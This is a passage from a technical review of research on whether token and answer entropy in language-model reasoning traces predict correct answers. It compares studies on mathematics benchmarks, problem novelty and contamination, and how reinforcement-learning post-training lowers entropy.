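The averages varied widely with difficulty and training. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation was 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.73 on algebra problems from MATH. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on the MATH problems. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that this model grew more certain on the harder problems as the correct answer became less likely.

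Another possible explanation is that the model often didn't finish its response. Responses have a maximum length, and the study treats every output without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If most continuations reached that limit before giving an answer, answer entropy would be low and the correct answer would look improbable, even if the model might have reached it with more room.

Guo measured answer entropy without sampling. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, read each solution one step at a time. After each step, Guo fed it the tokens of the correct answer in order and averaged its token entropy over them. For correct solutions, this average fell steadily in all seven subjects in MATH. For incorrect solutions, it was usually flat or rising in the subjects with lower accuracy. In the other subjects, it sometimes fell but stayed higher than for correct solutions.

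This method requires the correct answer, so nobody could use it to check answers in practice. It may also exaggerate the difference, because the correct answer conflicts with an incorrect solution but not with a correct one. For example, if an incorrect solution is leading to 42 when the true answer is 17, the reading model may give 4 a high probability as the next token. It then has to continue from a 1 that does not fit the solution, which could raise its entropy on the following token.

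Guo also calculated the probability of the correct answer's tokens, which did not consistently distinguish correct from incorrect solutions. The reading model often gave the correct answer a higher probability after an incorrect solution than after a correct one. This makes it harder to interpret the entropy curves as progress towards the correct answer.

### Does a steady fall predict a correct answer?

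Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether the way entropy falls over the course of a solution predicts whether the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each problem. After every step, Zhao sampled five short continuations and calculated the entropy of their answers. Zhao counted a solution as steady if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

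On GSM8K, 93.2% of the steady traces were correct, compared with 81.7% of the others. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Accuracy also fell with each additional rise in entropy:

| Number of rises | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: traces | MATH-500: correct | MATH-500: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 898 | 63.7% | 135 |
| 1 | 86.4% | 302 | 43.4% | 173 |
| 2 | 72.3% | 83 | 24.2% | 120 |
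| 3 or more | 63.9% | 36 | 9.7% | 72 |

The pattern is strong, but the shape of the trace may not be the cause. A trace counts as steady if its entropy is zero throughout, which happens when a problem is so easy that all continuations match from the start. The steady group therefore includes the easiest problems.

Sampling noise has a similar effect. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at every step. With only five sampled continuations per step, the measured entropy will still vary, and it will be higher than at the previous step about a third of the time. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this happens in only about one step in 20. The number of rises therefore depends partly on how uncertain the model is overall. It also depends on the number of steps, because a longer trace has more opportunities for a rise.

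Zhao checked some of these possibilities in a pilot study of 300 GSM8K problems. Doubling the number of continuations from five to ten left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, at about 21 percentage points, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Zhao adjusted for trace length, question length and the agreement between three complete solutions, the odds of a correct answer were still 2.4 times as high for steady traces. But agreement between three solutions is a crude measure of difficulty, since it has only three possible values.

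In the same pilot, the total fall in answer entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). Entropy fell slightly further on average in incorrect traces (0.68 nats) than in correct ones (0.59). Answer entropy usually ends near zero, so the total fall mostly reflects how uncertain the model was at the start. If the model is sure of the correct answer from the beginning, entropy can barely fall.

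In the pilot, the model got 63% of the problems right, compared with about 89% on the full GSM8K test, from which Zhao drew the 300 problems at random. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The result for the total fall comes only from the pilot and needs repeating.

Measuring answer entropy also takes many extra continuations. In the pilot, Zhao found that keeping the 74% of problems with steady traces gave 68.8% accuracy. Sampling three complete solutions per problem and keeping the same number of problems, those with the most agreement between solutions, gave 70.6% and used fewer tokens.

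### Why studies of AIME disagree

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that token entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect AIME 2024 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base. They concluded that token entropy measures confidence in the next token and may be a poor indicator of whether the solution is heading for the right answer.

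This does not contradict Zhao's result, because the two studies measured different things. A model's next-token entropy can fall while its uncertainty about the answer remains, for instance when it is working through routine algebra but is still uncertain whether its chosen method applies.

That explanation does not cover three other studies that also measured token entropy and did find a difference. In *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models' entropy on AIME 2024 fell more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) found that average entropy per step fell almost to zero in correct AIME 2025 traces but stayed flat, with occasional spikes, in incorrect ones. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports lower final entropy in correct traces for all five models and four datasets tested.

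| Study | Models | Problems | Token entropy in correct traces | Token entropy in incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Falls | Falls at a similar rate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning models | AIME 2024 | Falls sharply | Falls less |
| Gwak and colleagues | Reasoning models | AIME 2025 | Falls almost to zero | Flat, with spikes |
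| *InfoDensity* | Five models, including two Qwen3 base models | Four datasets | Falls to a lower level | Ends higher |

The most obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues used models without the training that produces long reasoning traces. In *InfoDensity*, too, the decline within correct traces was weaker for the two Qwen3 base models on MATH and on Omni-MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

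The way such models fail may also matter, because repetitive text is easy to predict and entropy can therefore fall even when the model is making no progress. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine incorrect solutions by Qwen3-14B-Base to several sets of problems, and it classified 60% as having broken down in some way, for example by repeating themselves or inventing theorems. In one AIME solution, the closely related Qwen3-8B-Base was still restating the same identity at step 245.

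Reasoning models can fail in a way that has the opposite effect. If a trace reaches the maximum length while the model is still trying new approaches, it ends before the model writes up a settled solution, when entropy is usually low. Jiang and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens in their evaluations. If many of the incorrect traces behind their curves hit such a cap, truncation alone would keep the curves high.

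The correct and incorrect curves also come largely from different questions, so the difference between them partly reflects problem difficulty, as a pooled AUROC does. Kim and colleagues had few correct solutions because each model solved only about 17% of AIME 2024 in a single attempt.

Gwak and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they also used entropy to choose between five answers to the same question. The table below shows their published results, averaged over three reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems.

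| Answer chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.7% |
| Lowest mean entropy | 39.2% |
| Highest self-certainty | 40.3% |
| Entropy varies most over the whole trace | 41.3% |
| Fewest sudden jumps in entropy between steps | 43.4% |

Choosing the trace with the lowest mean entropy was no better than choosing at random, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for most models. Choosing the trace with the fewest sudden jumps raised accuracy by nearly four percentage points. A change counted as a sudden jump if it was more than three standard deviations from that trace's average change. Longer traces have more chances to contain a sudden jump, so this rule probably favours shorter ones. Shorter traces are more often correct anyway, so the improvement may come partly from length.

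### Fluency or reasoning?

Kim and Kim tested whether confidence scores reflect reasoning or only fluency. They hid the earlier steps of a solution, hid the question, shuffled the sentences and had a much smaller model calculate the scores. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, averaged over three scores (entropy, self-certainty and log probability). The first three columns of results are averages over five sets of questions.

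| How the scores were calculated | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
| Earlier steps hidden | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% | 45.5% |
| Earlier steps and question hidden | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% | 42.9% |
| Sentences shuffled | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% | 44.4% |
| Scored by a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 32.8% |

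Most of the changes in the averages are small. If the question and the earlier steps are both hidden, the model sees only isolated sentences, so no score based on them can reflect whether the solution answers the question. Two other tests used only Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Rewording every sentence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Scoring only the beginning of each response worked about as well as scoring all of it, and slightly better for entropy.

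These results fit Kim and Kim's view that the scores mainly measure local fluency, but some come from cases where the normal scores barely helped in choosing an answer. On MATH-500, 95.6% of the Qwen3-8B answers chosen with the normal scores were correct, so the choice between answers made little difference. For Phi on GPQA-Diamond, the answers chosen with the normal scores were correct 21.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a random choice.

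GPQA-Diamond is more informative for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy there fell when the earlier steps were hidden, and also when the sentences were shuffled (by 7.6 points) and when the small model calculated the scores (by 19.2 points). On these difficult science questions, the normal scores apparently contained information that depends on context and on the ability of the model calculating them.

The figures are only a rough guide, because the paper is inconsistent. In its text, hiding the earlier steps raised Qwen's average accuracy by 0.75 points, but in its table, accuracy fell by 1.8. The paper also gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K as 36% in one place and the average for all three models as 90% in another.

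All the scores in these experiments are averages over a response, so the results do not apply to answer entropy or to local spikes. Kim and Kim tried to remove the effect of fluency from the average, in case it obscured a signal about reasoning. They took the ordinary self-certainty score and subtracted half of the score calculated with the question and earlier steps hidden. The paper's text reports a small improvement, but in its table, selecting answers by the new score gave correct ones slightly less often than ordinary self-certainty did on all five sets of questions.

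## Entropy on harder and unfamiliar problems, by type of task

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing hard problems with easier ones on standard mathematics tests. The original claim about flat entropy concerned unfamiliar problems rather than hard ones. Gamal Eldin's 18 physics tasks varied familiarity, difficulty and length together, so we cannot tell from them which of these changes had no effect on entropy. Other experiments have changed fewer things at a time, and entropy did not behave the same way in all of them.

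### Hard, long, reworded or new

A test can vary four properties of a problem that are easy to confuse.

A problem's difficulty is how often solvers fail it. Researchers estimate it from human labels, such as the levels in MATH, or by counting failures across a group of models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave competition mathematics problems to eight open-weight models and scored each problem by the share of models that got it wrong. The Spearman rank correlation between these scores and human difficulty labels, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on another. Human labels are therefore only a rough guide to which problems are hard for models.

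A task can become harder by requiring more steps while each step stays the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so going from 3 disks to 10 raises the number of moves from 7 to 1,023 without adding a rule. The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* become harder in this way.

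Paraphrasing a question, reordering its sentences or translating it may change a model's accuracy even though the correct answer stays the same. In one study, reordering the premises of grade-school problems cut accuracy by over 30%, according to a summary of earlier work in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

A problem's distance from the training data is how much it differs from anything the model was trained on. Researchers increase it by using new numbers, invented words or rules, or material published after training ended. A problem is novel when the model can't solve it by recalling a solution.

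Novel problems can be easy. The sum of two random 30-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in any text, but the method taught in primary school still gives the answer. Hard problems can also be familiar, since the solutions to old contest problems are often online.

It is difficult to change one property of a problem without changing others. New numbers stop a model from reciting a remembered answer, but they also alter the mathematical constraints, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. For example, replacing 12 × 10 with 17 × 13 makes a problem harder as well as less familiar.

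### Why novelty is hard to establish

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers have to look for indirect signs that a model has already seen a problem. One method is to show a model the start of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 39% of MATH-500 questions when shown the first 40% of the text, and more than half when shown the first 60%.

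*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures contamination on MATH, with higher scores for models that show more signs of having memorised the text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51%, compared with about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model. The Llama model appears to be the smallest of the three that Gamal Eldin tested. A version of GSM8K that kept the original wording but redefined the arithmetic operators produced no sign of contamination, so changing the rules may be one of the better ways to make a familiar-looking problem new.

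Human contestants did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the models discussed in *The Illusion of Thinking* did worse. If the 2025 problems were easier, some of the models had probably seen the 2024 problems during training.

Novelty also depends on the model. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing N and M within single digits leaves the reasoning the same, but GPT-4's accuracy ranged from close to 0 for one pair of numbers to close to 100% for another, over 60 attempts at each. Llama 3.1 8B never solved such problems at first, but solved them well after further training on examples, which made the problems much less novel for that model.

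A measured fall in accuracy on altered problems may not be reliable. GSM-Symbolic contains versions of 100 GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed. In the study that introduced it, the small model Gemma-7B scored 50% on the originals and 26% on the altered versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test and found 48% on both. Another small model, Phi-2, fell 20 points in the repeat, compared with 12 in the original study. With only 100 original problems, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

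### Ranking ten benchmarks by entropy

The results of the most extensive test of entropy across groups of tasks suggest the opposite of Gamal Eldin's. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro gave nine models ten sets of mathematics and science questions, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems and graduate-level science.

Their estimator of a model's accuracy on unmarked questions first reduces the token entropies of each response to ten summary statistics, including the mean, the maximum and several quantiles. A classifier trained on responses already marked right or wrong then turns these statistics into a probability that the response is correct. The estimator averages these probabilities over all the questions. If four responses had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the estimated accuracy would be 60%.

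Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, marked the answers by comparing them with the published solutions, and agreed with human judgment on 97% of 300 sampled cases. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on each of the 385 possible combinations of one to four benchmarks. The table shows the results for training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The correlations compare the estimated ranking of the benchmarks with the true ranking. The last two columns are for simpler estimators that used only one summary of entropy.

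| Model | Correlation, ten summaries | Average error (points) | Correlation, mean entropy only | Correlation, summed entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.96 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 0.96 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.94 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
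| Gemma-3 12B | 0.92 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Median | 0.95 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Eight of the nine models reached a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ten summaries. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, whose category means were flat in Gamal Eldin's experiment.

These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation almost certainly included the training benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro describe the correlations as covering only the benchmarks left out of training, which would be eight here. For eight items without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σd²/84, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and Σd² is always even. It can round to 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 or 0.90, but not to 0.96, 0.94 or 0.92, which all appear in the table. Every value in the table is possible with ten items.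 The paper also gives correlations for tests that left out a single benchmark, and a rank correlation can't be calculated from one item.

If the estimator placed those two benchmarks correctly, the correlation over the eight unseen benchmarks would be about 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.81 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. Five models, instead of eight, would reach 0.90. That is still good evidence that entropy can help rank unseen benchmarks, at least for most of these models.

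The choice of training benchmarks mattered more than the type of classifier. Training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench gave a median error of 9 points across the models, while training on GPQA and LiveMathBench, which are both hard, gave 26. A classifier trained on very few correct answers has little basis for identifying them on an easier test. The cleanest figures for unseen tasks come from training on nine benchmarks and estimating accuracy on the tenth, which gave a median error of 6 points for Phi-3.5-mini, 10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for GPT-OSS-20B.

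### Why the sum did better than the mean

For Llama-3.1-8B, an estimator based on mean entropy had a correlation of 0.61 and an average error of 28 points. Using summed entropy raised the correlation to 0.95 and cut the error to 6 points. The same contrast appears when entropy has to separate this model's right answers from its wrong ones within a benchmark:

| AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
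|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Summed entropy | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On the two harder sets, this model's mean entropy predicted failure barely better than guessing, but its summed entropy predicted failure well. The result for mean entropy supports Gamal Eldin.

Summed entropy is mean entropy multiplied by the number of tokens, so much of its advantage may come from length. Bao and colleagues found that solution length correlated with difficulty at 0.49 and 0.57 on their two sets of problems, while mean entropy correlated at only 0.26 and 0.24. Among problems the model had solved, the average correlation was 0.54 for length and 0.14 for mean entropy. A model tends to write more on problems that other models get wrong, even when its own answer is right.

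Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not include length alone among their simple estimators, so their results do not show how much entropy adds to token count. They also stopped every response at 2,048 tokens. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer is both wrong and as long as the limit allows, which would favour summed entropy even if entropy had nothing to do with the failure. This could matter most for models that write long reasoning traces.

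### How both studies can be right

The two studies also measure different things. Flatness depends on how much entropy changes, whereas a rank correlation depends only on order. In Gamal Eldin's replication with GPT-4o-mini, the groups from lowest to highest are Easy, Medium, Hard by errors and Medium, Easy, Hard by mean entropy, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. If entropy on the Easy problems had been 0.006 nats lower, the correlation would have been 1, and entropy would still have been flat by the 0.10-nat standard.

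Training on marked answers lets the classifier use small differences in entropy. It learns how a particular model's entropy usually relates to correctness, and outputs a probability that an answer is right. It also learns whether a higher score points to a right or a wrong answer, which can change between benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-20B, wrong answers usually had a *lower* average negative log-likelihood than right ones on GSM8K (AUROC 0.33), but a higher one on OlympiadBench (0.76). Someone with only unmarked answers to a new kind of problem could not tell which pattern applied.

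However, the labels added little to the ranking. The median correlation was 0.95 with ten summaries and 0.94 with the sum alone. Most of the disagreement with Gamal Eldin therefore comes from which summary of entropy each study used and how it judged success, with less coming from the classifier.

Entropy Sentinel does not settle the question of novelty either, because its benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and length as well as familiarity. GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the reasoning. The version of LiveMathBench that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used dates from May 2025, after the release of Llama-3.1-8B, so its problems were more likely to be new to that model. It was also extremely hard, and the nine models averaged 11% accuracy on it.

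### More steps of the same kind

Adding steps can lower accuracy without changing mean entropy per token, even if a model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose each step takes 20 tokens, of which 19 are certain, and whether the step is correct depends on the other one. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token 0.01, the entropy at that position is 0.056 nats.

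| Steps | Chance that every step is right | Mean entropy (nats) | Summed entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.0028 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.0028 | 2.80 |

The model here is perfectly calibrated at every step. Its mean entropy stays flat on longer problems because it is an average over tokens, while accuracy depends on getting every step right. Flat entropy therefore doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

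Real errors are less evenly spread. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on seven tasks in which they could add steps without changing the procedure. In one task, a coin starts heads up, a series of people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. With 50 people, accuracy was 46% for Qwen2.5-7B, 71% for Llama-3-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. The other tasks included multiplying long numbers and joining the last letters of words.

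Accuracy fell as steps were added, mostly because one or two kinds of mistake became more common. In the 50-person coin problems, 79% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from writing down the wrong person's name. Li and colleagues measured token entropy at the positions where each task's main errors occurred, and compared cases in which the model chose the right token with cases in which it chose a wrong one:

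| Entropy at critical tokens (nats), right / wrong | Coin flips | Long multiplication | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 / 0.097 | 0.000 / 0.200 | 0.035 / 0.230 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.017 / 0.512 | 0.107 / 0.429 | 0.152 / 0.694 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.009 / 0.258 | 0.015 / 0.195 | 0.002 / 0.139 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.021 / 0.382 | 0.000 / 0.059 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Wrong tokens had higher entropy in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which agrees with the spikes Zhu and colleagues found where reasoning first goes wrong. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the last-letter problems. It got only 53% of them right, and its entropy at the wrong tokens was zero to three decimal places, so monitoring entropy at those tokens would not have flagged its wrong answers.

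Averaging entropy over the whole response would dilute these differences, but Li and colleagues also used it token by token to trigger corrections while a model was writing. When entropy crossed a threshold, their method switched off one of the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the seven tasks by 6.8 points. When they gave the method the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, so the entropy trigger achieved about a third of the gain available from perfect detection.

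### New wording, same meaning

Rewording the input can change entropy without changing accuracy. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older models to classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each original sentence. Entropy here is over the four possible answers rather than the next token, so it cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

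Accuracy on originals and paraphrases differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. But the change in wording significantly affected entropy in five of the seven models, and the three Pythia models had higher entropy on the paraphrases.

However, accuracy had almost no room to fall, because guessing would be right 25% of the time and the models scored between 18% and 33%. With thousands of sentences, even a very small difference in entropy can be statistically significant. The experiment shows that entropy can change with wording alone, but it is a poor test of whether entropy predicts errors.

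Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also tested the effect of familiarity directly. Six of the models had trained on a public collection of text that included the original abstracts, so they compared sentences from those abstracts with similar ones published after the models were trained. Entropy changed significantly in five models, and accuracy in only one. The five included Qwen-7B, the only model that had not trained on that collection. Familiarity cannot easily explain Qwen-7B's change in entropy, so the newer abstracts may differ in topic or style.

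Rewording a question is more informative when researchers compare the answers. Bao and colleagues asked each question in seven ways and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. On one problem that Qwen3-8B had originally solved, it gave the correct option twice, a wrong option three times, and no readable answer twice, so only 4 pairs agreed. Disagreement between answers correlated with difficulty at 0.56 and 0.53, about twice the correlations for mean entropy, although the averages cover four models instead of eight. A model can give different answers to the same question while each response looks fairly certain.

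### Conflicting and missing information

Researchers can also change the evidence in the prompt instead of the question. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) showed models a few equations with a question mark in place of the operator, such as 8 ? 6 = 14 and 3 ? 5 = 8. The model had to infer that the question mark meant addition and solve another equation. In the conflicting version, one example, such as 7 ? 2 = 5, followed a different rule.

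A single bad example often misled the models, lowering accuracy by an average of 16 points across four models and two tasks, and by as much as 58 points. When Qwen3-4B changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer used the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

Qwen3-4B's mean entropy did reflect the problem at least partly, rising from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats with conflicting prompts. This would count as flat under the 0.10-nat margin, but it is a 22% increase and almost one standard deviation. If the published standard deviations describe the spread across responses, and both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a response to a conflicting prompt would have higher entropy than a response to a non-conflicting one about 74% of the time.

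The entropy reflected a conflict in the prompt, but not necessarily a mistake. A model may write several higher-entropy sentences about the odd example and still answer correctly. Jiao and colleagues do not compare the entropy of right and wrong answers to the same conflicting prompts.

The second task is closer to being truly novel. The model learns invented words from examples, such as "zandolex" for purple, and then has to translate one. No training text could have supplied the meanings, and without examples the models were right at most 8% of the time. With four examples, accuracy was between 82% and 99%, which shows that models can handle some novel tasks very well. However, the entropy figures cover only the arithmetic task.

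Removing information also increases uncertainty, but not for every question. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer reading questions ten times each while removing more and more of the passage. Entropy over the ten answers rose as accuracy fell. Van Buuren also selected a subset of 148 questions that had high entropy without the passage and almost none with it, so the rise in entropy in that subset was guaranteed. Without the passage, accuracy on those questions was 5%, although the most common answer still made up 52% of the responses on average.

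In the full sample of 400 questions, GPT-4o-mini gave varying answers without the passage to 175 of the questions it could answer with it. For another 41, it gave the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy of its answers was close to zero. The missing information had led the model to a different interpretation of these questions. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, it chose Asian football, but the missing passage was about American football.

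### Altered problems, code and puzzles

In the largest test of entropy on altered problems, entropy gave almost no indication of whether answers were correct. Mondorf and colleagues took 100 problem templates each for arithmetic, finance and engineering from three existing datasets, including GSM-Symbolic, and generated 1,000 versions of each template by changing names, numbers and other details. This made 100,000 problems per subject. The entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's responses had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.53.

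The low result on the arithmetic problems is surprising, because in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiment the same model's mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original GSM8K. The altered numbers may partly explain the drop, but the procedures also differed. Mondorf and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt and always took the most probable token, while Memoli Buffa and Del Corro gave no examples and sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Running both sets of problems under one procedure would show how much of the drop comes from the alterations.

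Other measurements on the same responses did predict failure. Mondorf and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on each response with those on 200 correct solutions to other versions of the same problem. The further a response was from the correct solutions, the more likely it was to be wrong, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.80. A simpler measure, the number of tokens that would have to change to match the nearest correct solution, reached 0.70 to 0.78. So the text of a response can be unusual even when its entropy is not high. Both measures need correct solutions to nearly identical problems, so they would not work for a new kind of problem.

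There is less evidence for code. Two of Li and colleagues' tasks come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and wrong tokens had higher entropy in all four models on both. But the models carried out the procedures step by step in words, for example tracking how deep they were in a set of folders, and did not write programs. When a model writes a program, a choice between two variable names can raise entropy without affecting whether the program works.

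For puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the results discussed here cover accuracy and response length. The table below therefore has no entropy measurements for program writing or abstract puzzles, two areas where researchers can easily create new problems and check answers automatically.

| Task type | What was varied | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (Gamal Eldin) | Familiarity, together with difficulty and length | 100% to 17% | Mean: 0.091 to 0.102 nats | Llama-3.1-70B |
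| Mathematics (Gamal Eldin) | Difficulty | 95% to 62% | Mean: 0.172 to 0.186 nats | GPT-4o-mini |
| Competition mathematics (Bao and colleagues) | Difficulty | Difficulty defined by other models' errors | Mean: correlation with difficulty of 0.26 and 0.24 | Eight open-weight models |
| Mathematics and science (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro) | Subject, difficulty and length | Varies by benchmark, down to 11% on average | Median correlation with accuracy after training on labels: 0.84 for the mean, 0.94 for the sum | Nine models, 3 to 20 billion parameters |
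| Step-by-step procedures, including two from coding exercises (Li and colleagues) | Number of steps | Falls as steps increase | Higher at wrong tokens than at right ones in 27 of 28 cases; no figure for whole responses | Four models, 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Causal sentences (Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues) | Wording | At most 1.3 points, near chance throughout | Over four options: significant change in five of seven models | Seven older models |
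| Causal sentences (Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues) | In the training data or published later | Significant in one of seven models | Over four options: significant change in five of seven models | Seven older models |
| Inferring a rule (Jiao and colleagues) | One conflicting example | Down 16 points on average over four models and two tasks | Mean: 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats on the arithmetic task | Qwen3-4B for entropy |
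| Reading questions (van Buuren) | Amount of the passage available | Falls as text is removed | Over sampled answers: rises on average, but near zero for 41 consistently wrong answers | GPT-4o-mini |
| Arithmetic, finance and engineering (Mondorf and colleagues) | Names, numbers and other details | Falls on the versions chosen to be difficult | AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 | Llama-3.1-8B |

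## How post-training changes the link between entropy and correctness

The models in these experiments also differ in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In distillation, it learns from the output or probabilities of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and becomes more likely to write ones like those that earned a reward.

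Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how post-training affects entropy. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, argue that advanced post-training makes entropy informative. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that reinforcement learning makes models far too confident in their wrong answers.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

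For mathematics and code, a program can check each final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the model answers each question several times. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

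The average reward on a question equals the total probability of the correct responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues point out that a model can maximise this reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. A model that divides its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward, so they are wrong to state that every optimal solution puts it all on one. The reward therefore neither requires entropy to collapse nor prevents it from collapsing.

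The updates themselves tend to concentrate probability on fewer responses. Suppose a model gives correct response A a probability of 0.5, correct response B 0.3 and wrong response C 0.2. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the basic form of the update, each response's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 for C. A and B are equally correct, but A gains more because the model produces it more often.

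Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. GRPO with four updates per batch lowered the model's entropy from about 0.37 to 0.018. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they left out all tokens with a negative advantage and at 0.88 when they left out all tokens with a positive advantage, so most of the drop in entropy comes from reinforcing successful responses. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was nearly the same in these two cases, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

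After such a collapse, mean entropy could be five times as high on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones and still count as flat under Gamal Eldin's 0.10-nat margin.

Raising the temperature does not necessarily undo the effects of post-training. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking typically gave its top token a probability above 90%. They tested temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6 with up to 16 attempts per problem. Higher temperatures made Qwen3-4B-Instruct more likely to solve a problem at least once, but made the Thinking version, which had extra reinforcement learning for reasoning, less likely to do so.

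### How accuracy can rise while the signal disappears

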